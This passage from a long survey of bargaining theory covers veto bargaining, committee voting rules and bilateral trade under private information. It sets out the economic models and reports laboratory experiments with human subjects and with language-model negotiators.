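One consequence is that the proposer offers fewer options to a veto player who is likely to agree with him, because he worries less about a veto. Most theories of delegation predict the opposite, that a boss gives more freedom to an expert who shares the boss's aims. Kartik and colleagues point to the 2007 bill to fund the Iraq war, which set a deadline for withdrawing troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it, and the next version replaced the deadline with vague criteria that gave him more discretion. The case fits their account, but legislatures also give the executive discretion because it knows more, and that motive is hard to separate from the wish to avoid a veto.

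The model assumes that only the proposer can supply the options, as when a search committee finds the candidates for a job or a salesperson decides which products to bring out. Even a veto player who knows what she wants therefore needs the proposer to offer a menu.

### When a refusal brings another offer

So far, the proposer has been able to commit to a single offer or menu. In practice, he can often make another offer after a veto, and the party with the veto may refuse an offer she would otherwise accept because she expects a better one.

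The same problem arises in sales. A seller who asks a high price and gets no answer concludes that the buyer values the product less, and lowers the price. A buyer who foresees this waits, even if she would have paid the first price. According to the Coase conjecture, which Ronald Coase proposed in 1972, a seller who can keep making offers to a patient buyer ends up with hardly more than the lowest price that any buyer would pay, so being the only one who can make proposals gives him almost no advantage.

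Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, ask whether the same happens to a proposer who faces a veto. He makes one offer per round until the veto player accepts, and he cannot commit to later offers. In what they call a skimming equilibrium, he starts with a high offer and then lowers it, and at each step the veto players with the highest remaining ideal points accept. If both sides are patient, she waits until the offer is close to her ideal point and then accepts it. She has no reason to wait longer, unlike a buyer, who always wants a lower price.

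A falling series of offers therefore has nearly the same result as the full menu. In the uniform example, the proposer's expected loss approaches 1/3, which is the best he could achieve even with commitment and better than he does with a single offer of 2/3. Ali and colleagues show that when the full menu is optimal and some veto players want no change, his payoff in every equilibrium approaches the best he could achieve with commitment as patience grows.

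Most of the Oregon officials cut their budgets little or not at all after losing a vote. State law let them hold several votes on a year's budget. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) models how officials unsure of turnout might exploit this, and implies that each proposal should be somewhat lower than the last. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three proposed a larger one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Still, 25 of the 42 won the second vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as school closure came nearer, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed sides. The school year also sets a deadline, so these results are weak evidence against a theory that assumes endless offers to patient people.

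### Leapfrogging

The inability to commit hurts a proposer when the full menu is not his best one. Suppose the veto player is either low, with an ideal point of 0.4, or high, with an ideal point of 0.75, and the chance of high is 70%. Each side's loss is the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Either type would accept 0.8, so the proposer can get 0.8 for certain by offering it. He would do better with a menu of two points, 0.5 and 1. The low player takes 0.5. The high player is equally far from both, and if she takes 1, the average outcome is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

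He can't get this result by starting at 1 and coming down. If the high player accepted 1, the proposer would conclude from a refusal that he faced the low player, and he would offer 0.8 next. But 0.8 is almost exactly what the high player wants, so she refuses 1 too. When both are patient, he ends up with about 0.8.

In Ali and colleagues' solution, which they call leapfrogging, the proposer starts with the low offer, slightly less than 0.5. The low player accepts it and the high player refuses. After a refusal, the proposer knows he faces the high player and demands 1 in every later round. She accepts because 1 is closer to her ideal point than the fallback is, and because he has no reason to compromise later, since no low player remains who might refuse.

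Neither player gains by behaving differently. If the low player refused the opening offer, the proposer would assume she was the high player and demand 1 forever, which she would never accept. The high player finds 0.5 and 1 equally good, so the opening offer is just far enough below 0.5 that she loses nothing by waiting a round for 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that offer is 0.45. A seller cannot use this strategy, because a buyer who would pay a high price would also accept a low one.

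The result extends well beyond two possible veto players. Ali and colleagues assume that the veto player's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal point, that the proposer's payoff is concave, and that his best menu runs from some point c to 1. If equilibria exist and both sides are patient enough, at least one equilibrium gives the proposer almost everything he could get with commitment. An equilibrium in which his offers only fall does not achieve this unless the full menu is optimal. In the leapfrogging equilibrium they construct, he first offers the fallback, which veto players with ideal points below c/2 accept. He then makes a high offer and lowers it over time, stopping at c.

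He may not get it, however, because under similar assumptions there is also a skimming equilibrium, in which both sides expect him to keep compromising and he gets only what the full menu would give him. Ali and colleagues interpret the choice between the two equilibria as a matter of norms. Under the unfavourable norm, a proposer can be worse off than if he could make only one offer.

Leapfrogging also fails if the low player refuses the opening offer by accident, because the proposer then draws the wrong conclusion and both end up with the fallback. Several of the language models that Bin Tareaf tested in the ultimatum game refused offers that a payoff-maximizer would accept, so a proposer facing one of them could not safely infer much from a refusal.

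### A program that commits to its future offers

A software proposer might avoid the problem if its principal could fix the whole series of offers in advance. The benefit depends on what the principal would get without this commitment.

In the uniform example, the ability to commit is worth nothing if both sides are patient. Ali and colleagues prove that no series of offers can beat the best mechanism that ends in one round. An agreement reached after t rounds is worth δᵗ times as much as the same agreement today. A lottery that yields the agreement today with probability δᵗ and the fallback otherwise has the same value. Delay therefore achieves nothing that a lottery could not, and in this example no lottery beats the full menu's expected loss of 1/3. A principal who programs the agent to make one final offer of 2/3 even raises the expected loss to 0.407.

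With the low and high players, commitment does raise the proposer's payoff. The program proposes 1 until waiting has reduced the value of an agreement by about 29%, and then proposes 0.8. The high player is just willing to accept 1 at once, because the delay offsets the advantage of 0.8, which is much closer to her ideal point. The low player waits for 0.8. The proposer's expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.87, compared with 0.85 from leapfrogging and 0.80 from falling offers. This payoff also no longer depends on which norm the two sides follow.

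The program has to hold out for a certain length of time, however many offers it sends. If an agreement loses 10% of its value per day, a loss of 29% takes a little over three days. During that time the principal has the same temptation as a human proposer, because after the first refusal they would gain by stopping the program and restarting it with a softer schedule. A veto player who thinks this possible will refuse 1 and wait. The schedule works only if she can see it and has good reason to believe that the principal cannot change it. Her own software might commit first to refusing everything except her ideal point, and the proposer would then have to choose between that point and the fallback.

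## Committees that decide by majority or unanimity

The school officials in Oregon knew that nobody else could propose a budget. In a committee, though, members usually share the right to propose, so someone who votes against a plan today may write the next one. A proposer must win as many votes as the voting rule requires, and what each member will accept depends on their chance of proposing later.

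### The price of a vote

David Baron and John Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) contains the standard model of such a committee, which extends Rubinstein's alternating offers to more than two parties. A committee of n members divides a sum of 1. In each round, one member, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If it gets enough votes, the game ends. Otherwise the sum shrinks to δ times its size and a new round begins.

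Before each lottery, all members are in the same position, so each expects 1/n of the sum still available. Voting no today is therefore worth δ/n. A proposer who offers a member δ/n gets that member's vote and has no reason to offer more. Under majority rule (with n odd), the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own, and under unanimity they need n − 1. The proposer keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n) under majority rule

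1 − δ(n − 1)/n under unanimity

With three members and δ = 0.9, the proposer must offer another member 30% of the sum to win their vote. Under majority rule the proposer needs one other vote, so they keep 70% and the third member gets nothing. Under unanimity the proposer needs both other votes, still at 30% each, and keeps 40%.

Before the lottery, each member's expected share is a third of the sum under either rule, but majority rule is riskier. A member who isn't chosen to propose is equally likely to get 30% or nothing under majority rule, but is certain to get 30% under unanimity.

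The table shows the proposer's share for larger committees and for rounds so short that δ is almost 1.

| Members | Majority, δ = 0.9 | Unanimity, δ = 0.9 | Majority, δ near 1 | Unanimity, δ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| 101 | 55.4% | 10.9% | 50.5% | 1.0% |

Fast rounds remove the advantage of making the first offer in a committee that needs unanimity, as they do between two parties. Under majority rule, the proposer still keeps more than half of what is being divided, because the other members compete for a place in the majority and a member who refuses an offer may get nothing in the next round. The right to propose should therefore stay valuable under majority rule, even for agents that vote every second.

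All of this assumes that members behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before. If they can reward or punish one another for earlier votes, larger committees of patient members can sustain many other divisions.

### How people divide money under the two rules

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 students at Oxford play the three-person game for £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Every member wrote a proposal and voted on the other two, and a lottery chose the proposal that counted. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each student played 15 times for money, in a new group each time.

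Under majority rule, the proposers who left one member out kept a little under 60% on average, compared with the predicted 70%. Fewer than 5% of proposers asked for more than 68%. Proposers left a member out more often as they gained experience. In the first game, about half the proposals split the money equally among all three members, and only one in five left somebody out. In the last ten games, more than three quarters did.

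Under unanimity, 99% of proposers asked for between 31% and 40%, much closer to the prediction. But a fair-minded person would also offer an equal split, so the experiment cannot separate fairness from self-interest.

Under majority rule, 87% of first proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity, although theory predicts that they all pass under either rule. Part of this gap arises because a proposer needs one other person's consent under majority rule and two people's under unanimity. But individuals also refused more often when they had a veto. When offered the amount that theory predicts will win a vote, they refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. The rule made no difference to how often they refused larger offers.

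Miller and Vanberg think people refuse offers less often under majority rule because they fear the next proposer will leave them out. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so holding out for more looks safe. In the few cases they could check, holding out gained people little. The average refused offer was 28% of the sum, and the next offer to the same person averaged 32%, but the sum had shrunk by a tenth, so the new offer was worth only 28.8% of the original sum.

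These results bear on an argument James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made in 1962. Unanimity protects every member from decisions that would harm them, but it also gives every member a reason to hold out, and the time lost in haggling may outweigh that protection. Miller and Vanberg add that a committee deciding by unanimity would adopt every plan that benefits all its members only if somebody put each one to a vote, which the voting rule does not ensure.

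Real negotiations seldom use a lottery to pick the proposer, and Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed it in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*. Their 105 participants in Vienna bargained in groups of three. They saw a triangle of possible divisions of the money on a screen and could click on any division at any time. The money shrank by 10% every ten seconds. A game ended when two people (under majority rule) or all three (under unanimity) had stayed on the same division for five seconds.

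| | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Games that took longer than ten seconds | 25% | 46% |
| Average time to agreement | 8.3 seconds | 24.0 seconds |
| Share of the money lost through delay | 4% | 15% |
| Most common division | Two people take half each (50% of games) | Equal thirds (90% of games) |

Unanimity again caused more delay, so the lottery does not explain the earlier result. The proposer's advantage, however, did depend on the lottery. Under majority rule, the person who first clicked on the final division got less than their best-paid partner in 23% of games and more in about 12%. Tremewan and Vanberg suggest that the third person could break up a provisional equal split between the other two only by offering one of them more than half. Moving early still helped, since the first person to click on anything earned 36% of the money on average and the others 30%. The large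 share that Baron and Ferejohn predict for the proposer comes from a rule that lets only one member propose at a time.

Delay can benefit a group when the sum may grow. Suppose three members can divide 10 today, or wait for a sum that they expect to be worth 12 in today's terms. Each expects 4 from waiting. Under majority rule, the proposer buys one vote for 4, keeps 6 and settles today, so the group gets 2 less than it would expect from waiting. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to buy two votes and would keep only 2, which is less than 4, so everyone waits. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested this prediction in a laboratory and found support for it both where unanimity should do better and where the two rules should do equally well.

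### One veto among several voters

Many committees decide by majority but give one member a veto. The United Nations Security Council gives one to each of its five permanent members. In the three-person game, suppose that a proposal needs the veto player's vote and one other. Call the veto player's expected share V and each other member's W, so that V + 2W = 1. When the veto player proposes, they buy one vote for δW. When one of the others proposes, they have to buy the veto player's vote for δV. Averaging over the three possible proposers gives

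V = (1/3)(1 − δW) + (2/3)δV

and the solution is V = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). With δ = 0.9 the veto player expects 73%. The same method gives the shares when two or three members have a veto.

| Members with a veto | Expected share of each veto player | Expected share of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% |
| One | 73.3% | 13.3% |
| Two | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Three (unanimity) | 33.3% | – |

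A veto helps a committee member most when no other member has one. If every member has a veto, as under unanimity rule, no member can expect to get more than under simple majority rule.

The single veto player expects a larger share when the players are more patient, rising from 43% if δ is 0.5 to 96% if it is 0.99. Winter proved in 1996 that the others' share approaches zero as δ approaches 1, and Nunnari starts from that result. Software agents that exchange proposals in seconds lose little by waiting, so a single veto player among them could capture nearly the whole sum, unless the agents have some other reason to settle quickly.

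To gain from the veto, the veto player also has to propose sometimes. If only the other two can propose, V equals δV, so V must be zero, and the veto player accepts a share of zero, like the responder in an ultimatum game. McCarty (2000) studied such combinations of rights in a model where members can differ in their chance of proposing and in how many votes are needed to override them. According to Wikisum's *McCarty*, a set of student notes on the article, he found that proposal rights and veto rights usually strengthen each other, but that veto rights stop mattering when proposal rights are distributed very unequally. Members with the same partial veto can also lose its benefit if they have to compete for one place in a coalition, because a proposer leaves out whichever of them demands more.

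In an experiment that Miller and Vanberg summarise, Kagel and colleagues (2010) gave one of three people a veto. The veto players got larger shares whether or not they proposed, and the groups took longer to agree.

The 2021 version of Nunnari's study shows that a veto player can end up with nearly everything in a committee where each division stays in force until the next one passes. Suppose the committee has 60 tokens per round and the current division is 30 for the veto player, 30 for member 1 and 0 for member 2. If member 2 cared only about today, they would vote for any change that gave them a token. A patient member 2 asks for more, because if they propose next, they can take all 30 tokens that the veto player doesn't hold, and each token the veto player gains leaves less to take. In Nunnari's equilibrium, the poorer member demands δ/(3 − 2δ) times what the richer one has, where δ is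 the discount factor.

With δ = 0.75, that fraction is a half. The veto player offers 15 tokens to member 2, takes 45 and leaves member 1 with nothing. The next time the veto player proposes, member 1 is the poorer member and accepts 7.5, so the veto player gets 52.5. With δ = 0.5, the veto player gets 52.5 from the first proposal and about 58 from the second. The veto player's share never falls along this path, because the veto player rejects any cut to it once another member has nothing.

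However, a patient veto player accepts some cuts while everyone still has something. Suppose the veto player has 15, the other two members have 40 and 5, and the discount factor δ is 0.75. The veto player then accepts as little as 12.5 from a proposer who leaves the third member with nothing, because that member will later vote for a proposal in return for very little. Nunnari finds that in a committee that decides only once, a veto player never votes for a smaller share than they already have.

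This drift requires only that the veto player has some chance to propose. A veto player who can never propose keeps their original share forever. When members are patient enough, there are also equilibria in which everyone keeps something.

Nunnari tested the theory on 96 students in San Diego, who divided 60 tokens in groups of three. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a probability of 0.5 in half the sessions and 0.75 in the rest. The lower probability represented less patient players. As predicted, the veto players' average share rose from round to round, and it rose faster in the sessions with the lower probability. Once a veto player had at least 40 tokens, the group switched to a division that gave them fewer than 40 in only 2 to 3% of rounds.

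The theory predicts that the first new proposal will leave somebody with nothing, but the participants didn't abandon roughly equal divisions that quickly. Divisions that gave each member at least 15 tokens survived 80% of rounds in the patient groups and 55% in the others. Nunnari counts this against his theory. It might also mean that some patient groups had settled into one of the equilibria in which such divisions last longer, although a preference for fairness would produce much the same result.

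### Language models as proposers

In an early experiment with language models, *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project. They had to settle five issues, such as an airport's location and funding, with 720 possible deals. One agent ran the project and proposed the final deal, and another supplied the money and had a veto. A deal succeeded if it met the private minimum scores of at least five parties, including those two. With the best of several prompts, copies of GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games and met all six parties' minimums in 33%.

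The result depended heavily on the proposer. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told the proposer to be greedy, the success rate fell to 27%. Making a party with environmental demands greedy instead reduced it only to 57%. Giving the proposer's role to the weaker GPT-3.5 reduced it to 50%. Both models are now several generations old. The funder could not cast its veto, because a program checked the final deal against the minimum scores and no agent voted on it.

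Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had models cast binding votes. (He is not the Ali who co-wrote the paper on leapfrogging.) Each model represented one of three groups, with instructions to get the best payoff for it. One party could publicly ask for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. The study opens with this game, played by copies of Qwen3-Next-80B under unanimity:

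| Plan | Parties that gain | Requesting party | Proposer | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (requested) | 3 | 58 | 51 | 60 |
| P2 (offered) | 2 | 33 | 77 | 71 |
| P4 | 3 | 47 | 57 | 50 |
| P3 (fallback) | 0 | 42 | 41 | 42 |

The requesting party asked for P1, but the proposer offered P2, under which the requesting party would have lost nine points. It voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone got the fallback.

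The proposer could have foreseen this from the payoffs. P2 can't pass if each party votes for its own interest, so the choice is between P1, which gives the proposer 51 points, and P4, which gives it 57. By offering P2, it ended up with 41, 16 fewer than it would have had with P4. A record of the votes would show the requesting party as the one that blocked an agreement, although it had asked for a plan that was better for all three.

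P2 also has the largest total, 181 points against 169 for P1 and 154 for P4. If the proposer could have given away ten of its 77 points, everyone would have preferred P2 to the fallback. Miller and Vanberg answer the complaint that unanimity blocks projects with large total gains by arguing that the winners can, in principle, compensate the losers. Ali's agents could not transfer points to one another, so a veto that protected one group could also lower the total for all three.

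Ali first compared the two voting rules with GPT-4.1, using 12 games in which the parties' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which would benefit everyone. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Ali ran the ending of each game twice, once with the proposer seeing the others' messages and once with it seeing only the plans they named, which gave 24 votes under each rule.

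Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one party worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity prevented all the harm but left the parties with the fallback in 22 cases where a compromise better for all three was on the list. The other two parties made 24 counteroffers under unanimity and never proposed that compromise. In six further games where the parties' interests coincided, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

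The Oxford students adapted their proposals to the rule much better. Nearly all of them offered close to equal shares when they needed everyone's vote. Their task was easier in some respects because they could divide the money in any proportion and an equal split is an obvious choice. They also played 15 games and saw which proposals failed, whereas each of Ali's games was new to the model.

Ali then tested whether telling the proposer how many parties would gain under each plan would help it. He used Qwen3-Next-80B and 60 games, each with four plans like those in the table. In each game, two copies of the proposer got the same payoffs, request and instructions, but one also got the count, which took only simple arithmetic on numbers both copies already had.

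In an earlier set of 60 games, the aid had included a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, and agreements that benefited everyone rose from 1 to 37. Ali couldn't tell how much of this increase came from the reminder, so both copies got it in the final experiment. There, the counts raised these agreements from 6 to 31 of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5). A mutual gain passed only with the counts in 26 games and only without them in one.

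The votes matched the theoretical prediction. The voters approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have reduced its points. But the design made this likely, because each voter saw its own payoff from the offer next to its fallback, and Ali had chosen the model after a screening test that included such votes. A smaller model failed the screening.

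In all 60 games, the requesting party asked for a plan that benefited everyone, so a protocol that put its request to the vote would have offered such a plan every time. Picking one of the four plans at random would have done so half the time, so 31 of 60 is about what chance would produce. Without the counts, the model did far worse than chance because it tended to choose the plan with the highest payoff for its own group, which could not pass.

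The counts probably did not make the proposer reason backwards from the vote. A proposer that did so would always have offered the compromise that gave its own group more, like P4 in the table. With the counts, the model offered that plan in 14 of 60 games and the plan the other party had requested in 17. The proposer's display showed a three next to both plans, and Ali notes that a model could succeed by picking any plan with a three next to it.

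The study has several limitations. Ali is its only author, and he designed each experiment in response to the one before without correcting for the number of comparisons across the series. One model played every role in each experiment, so the results don't show how a mixed committee would behave. Both models date from 2025. The payoffs were public, the list of plans was short, and the proposer had only one chance to make a proposal. When votes were binding, Ali tested the counts only under unanimity. Under majority rule, the counts might help a proposer find two parties that gain at the expense of the third.

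### Language models as voters

Ali's voters faced a single final offer, so they had no reason to hold out for a better one. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave five agents up to 15 rounds and required four of them to agree. The agents took turns proposing one of 1,024 possible deals covering five issues. One agent had secret instructions to prevent any agreement.

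Under a four-fifths rule, the blocker can't stop a deal alone. But if it always votes no, the other four must all agree, so each of them in effect holds a veto. The rule then causes the holdout problem that Buchanan and Tullock feared from unanimity.

Every game had at least seven deals that met the minimum scores of all four honest agents. In the main setting, two of these four had instructions to bargain hard. Copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash still reached agreement in only 47% of games, and copies of Grok-4.1-Fast in 41.5%. The honest agents often proposed deals that would have satisfied all four, but only about one in ten of these proposals passed. Successful games took between 12 and 13 rounds on average. Since the payoffs did not shrink from round to round, only the approaching round limit pressed the agents to settle.

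Sarker and colleagues tested whether the agents would do better if they remembered whom to trust. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and after each game every agent scored the others' trustworthiness. By the fifth game, the agents gave the blocker the lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method. But having these scores did not significantly increase the number of agreements.

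The scores helped once the prompt explained how to use them in proposals and votes. In a setting with only one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini's rose by up to 16 points in that setting and did not change significantly in the main one. Agents that got the same instructions with constant or random scores showed no reliable gain, so the instructions alone weren't enough. The gain also didn't depend on more accurate scores, since Grok did nearly as well when it received the instructions along with scores it had formed without the instructions.

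Most failures were near misses, in which both the blocker and an honest agent refused an acceptable deal. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. Sarker and colleagues read the agents' private reasoning and found that the honest agent had usually identified the blocker, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that this made its own vote decisive. Some agents concluded from the blocker's refusal that the deal would fail anyway, and one voted no for this reason in the last round, when no better deal could follow.

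Refusing earlier isn't necessarily a mistake, and the hard bargainers had instructions to hold out. People with a veto also refused more often in the Oxford experiment, but the students nearly always reached a deal in the end.

Other models had no such difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games without any trust scores, and its agents almost never accepted less than their minimum. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% the deal was invalid because an agent had accepted less than its fallback. A principal who looked only at the agreement rate would have preferred GPT-5.4-Mini despite these invalid deals.

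Kang and Yairi's *The Impact of Protocol Mechanics and Model Capacity on Emergent Behavior*, presented in Japan in 2026, compared large and lightweight models under different voting rules and turn orders. The lightweight models also settled too early and made poor decisions. The large models did not use majority rule against a minority and came close to standard fair compromises, such as the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Kang and Yairi attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly.

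GPT-4.1 behaved differently in Ali's games, where every plan that passed by majority hurt someone. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Ali told each agent to get the best payoff for its own group. His menus also had only one compromise among eight plans, and a proposer could easily overlook it. Whether an AI committee spares its minority under majority rule probably depends on such details, and a veto would better protect a principal who might end up in the minority.

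The lightweight models also did worse when they moved last in a fixed order, and a random order reduced this disadvantage. With a known deadline, theory predicts that the last mover does better if it makes the final offer. Baron and Ferejohn's lottery gives every member the same chance to propose, so it would also spread any disadvantage from turn order evenly across the principals.

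## A buyer and a seller who each hide their value

A buyer and a seller haggling over a used machine usually know only their own reservation prices, unlike the language models in Fuad Ali's committee games, which could read what every plan was worth to the others. The buyer and seller can each gain by misstating their reservation price, so they may hold out for a better deal and lose a sale that would benefit both. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, no bargaining rules can rule out such losses.

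### The theorem

A seller owns one indivisible object, and one buyer wants it. Each knows their own value for the object and treats the other's as a random number from some interval. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that every value in each interval is possible, and that the intervals overlap, so a sale could benefit both sides but isn't certain to. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they judge an uncertain gain by its average.

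Under these assumptions, no mechanism meets all of the following conditions:

- The buyer gets the object whenever they value it more, and otherwise the seller keeps it (ex post efficiency).
- Each side does best on average by reporting its value truthfully if the other side does too (the weaker version of incentive compatibility).
- Nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part (the interim participation constraint).
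- No outsider adds money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

Rules that meet any three of them do exist.

The result covers every protocol, however many offers and messages it allows. In any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then play their equilibrium strategies for them. A party who gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, which cannot happen in equilibrium. Every game therefore has an equivalent honest mechanism (economists call this the revelation principle), so if no honest mechanism is efficient, no game is either.

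### Why honesty costs more than the sale is worth

Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer's value is higher than the seller's half the time, and the gap in those cases averages 1/3. If they traded in all of those cases and no others, the average surplus across all cases would be 1/6.

A buyer who values the object at 0.60 can pretend to value it at 0.59. They would then get it as often and on the same terms as an honest buyer with value 0.59, but gain 0.01 more each time. Reporting 0.60 honestly must bring at least this much extra. Under an efficient mechanism, a buyer who reports 0.59 gets the object 59% of the time, because that is how often the seller's value is lower, so the extra gain is 0.0059. Adding up these steps from 0 gives a buyer with value b an expected gain of b²/2, plus whatever a buyer with value 0 expects, which cannot be negative.

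The average of b²/2 is 1/6. The seller can likewise pretend to value the object slightly more than they do, so a seller with value s must expect a gain of at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the two sides need an average gain of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

For other distributions, write F₁(t) for the probability that the seller's value is below t and F₂(t) for the probability that the buyer's is. The shortfall is

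∫ F₁(t)(1 − F₂(t)) dt

taken over the range where the intervals overlap. The product inside the integral is the probability that a sale at price t would benefit both sides. It is positive everywhere inside the overlap, so there is always a shortfall.

An outsider can cover the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. If a sale takes place, the buyer pays the seller's reported value, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, and the outsider pays the difference. For example, if the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller gets 0.7 and the outsider pays 0.3. Neither side can improve its price by lying, because its own report decides only whether a sale takes place. The subsidy averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller average subsidy is enough.

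### What bargaining achieves without a subsidy

If the seller makes one final offer at price p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p, so a seller with value s has an expected gain of (p − s)(1 − p). This is largest at p = (1 + s)/2. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks for 0.7 and fails to trade with any buyer whose value is between 0.4 and 0.7. Averaged over all seller values, the expected gain is 1/12 for the seller and 1/24 for the buyer, for a total of 1/8.

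Chatterjee and Samuelson studied another protocol in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In the equilibrium where each side's price rises linearly with its value, a seller with value s names (2/3)s + 1/4 and a buyer with value b names (2/3)b + 1/12. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and the average surplus is 9/64.

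| Rules | Chance of a sale | Average surplus | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency, before any subsidy | 50% | 0.167 | – | – |
| Both name a price at once | 28% | 0.141 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Seller makes one final offer | 25% | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Buyer makes one final offer | 25% | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Fixed price of 0.5, which either may refuse | 25% | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
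| A broker sets the terms for maximum profit | 12.5% | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The broker keeps the remaining 0.042. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker makes the most money, when the two sides can trade only through that broker, by blocking every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/2.

Without outside money, the sales in this example must have an average gap of at least 1/2 under any rules. If every mutually beneficial sale took place, the average would be only 1/3, so some sales with small gaps have to fail. Losing only the sales with a gap below 1/4 raises the average to 1/2 with the smallest loss of total gain, and this is what happens when both sides name a price at the same time. No rules can therefore produce an expected total gain above 9/64. A seller with the right to make the final offer would still keep it, since it brings them 0.083 instead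 of 0.070.

People do shade their prices in this way. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which buyers' and sellers' prices over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

The 9/64 also depends on both sides walking away when the buyer's price is below the seller's. If the item is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller names 0.52 and the buyer 0.48. Each can then work out the other's value from the price, so both know they have given up a surplus of 0.2 and will want to try again. But if they had expected a second try, they would have named different prices in the first.

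### When the assumptions fail

If the seller's value lies between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's between 0.6 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 is efficient, because the buyer always values the item more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves it. If every value in between has even a small probability, the impossibility result applies again.

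Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on how each side values money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that each side's utility rises in proportion to its money. They find that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect the two sides' preferences too strongly. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion also makes it possible, and argue that realistic levels can suffice. An agent trained to maximize its average profit would be risk-neutral, so the impossibility theorem may describe such agents better than it describes people.

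More traders also reduce the loss. In the uniform example, a single buyer and seller can achieve at most 84% of the possible surplus. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) cites Gresik and Satterthwaite's calculation that six buyers and six sellers achieve 99.3%.

### Consent before anyone knows their value

The participation constraint is the easiest of the four conditions to relax, because it depends on when the parties sign. William Vickrey had shown that efficiency without outside money is generally impossible if honesty must be each party's best choice whatever the others do. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be best on average, given each party's beliefs about the others. They showed that, under a condition on those beliefs, the budget could then balance. Their method makes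 each party bear the average effect of its report on everyone else.

Applied to the uniform example, the method gives the object to whoever values it more. The buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (b² − s²)/2

whether or not the object changes hands, and a negative amount means that the seller pays. A buyer with value b who reports r gets the object with probability r, and the report adds r²/2 to the payment. Their gain, br − r²/2, is largest when r = b, so they report honestly. The same holds for the seller. All worthwhile sales take place, and no outsider pays anything.

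Before they know their values, the buyer and seller each expect to gain 1/12, so both should sign. Once they know them, buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 expect to lose and would rather not sign. For example, a buyer with a value of 0 never gets the object but pays 1/12 on average.

A manufacturer and a supplier could sign such a contract before they know next year's costs and demand. The contract must be binding, because a right to quit after learning one's value would bring back the interim constraint. The current rules also affect who is willing to sign. A seller who can make a final offer already expects 1/12, so the contract alone would give them no gain. The buyer's expected gain would rise from 1/24 to 1/12, so the buyer could pay the seller part of that increase for signing.

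### Starting from shared ownership

In the theorem, if the two don't agree, the seller keeps the whole object and the buyer gets none of it. Cramton and colleagues studied two partners who each own part of a firm and keep their shares if they don't agree. Each privately knows what the whole firm is worth to them, and the outcome is efficient only if the partner who values it more buys the other out.

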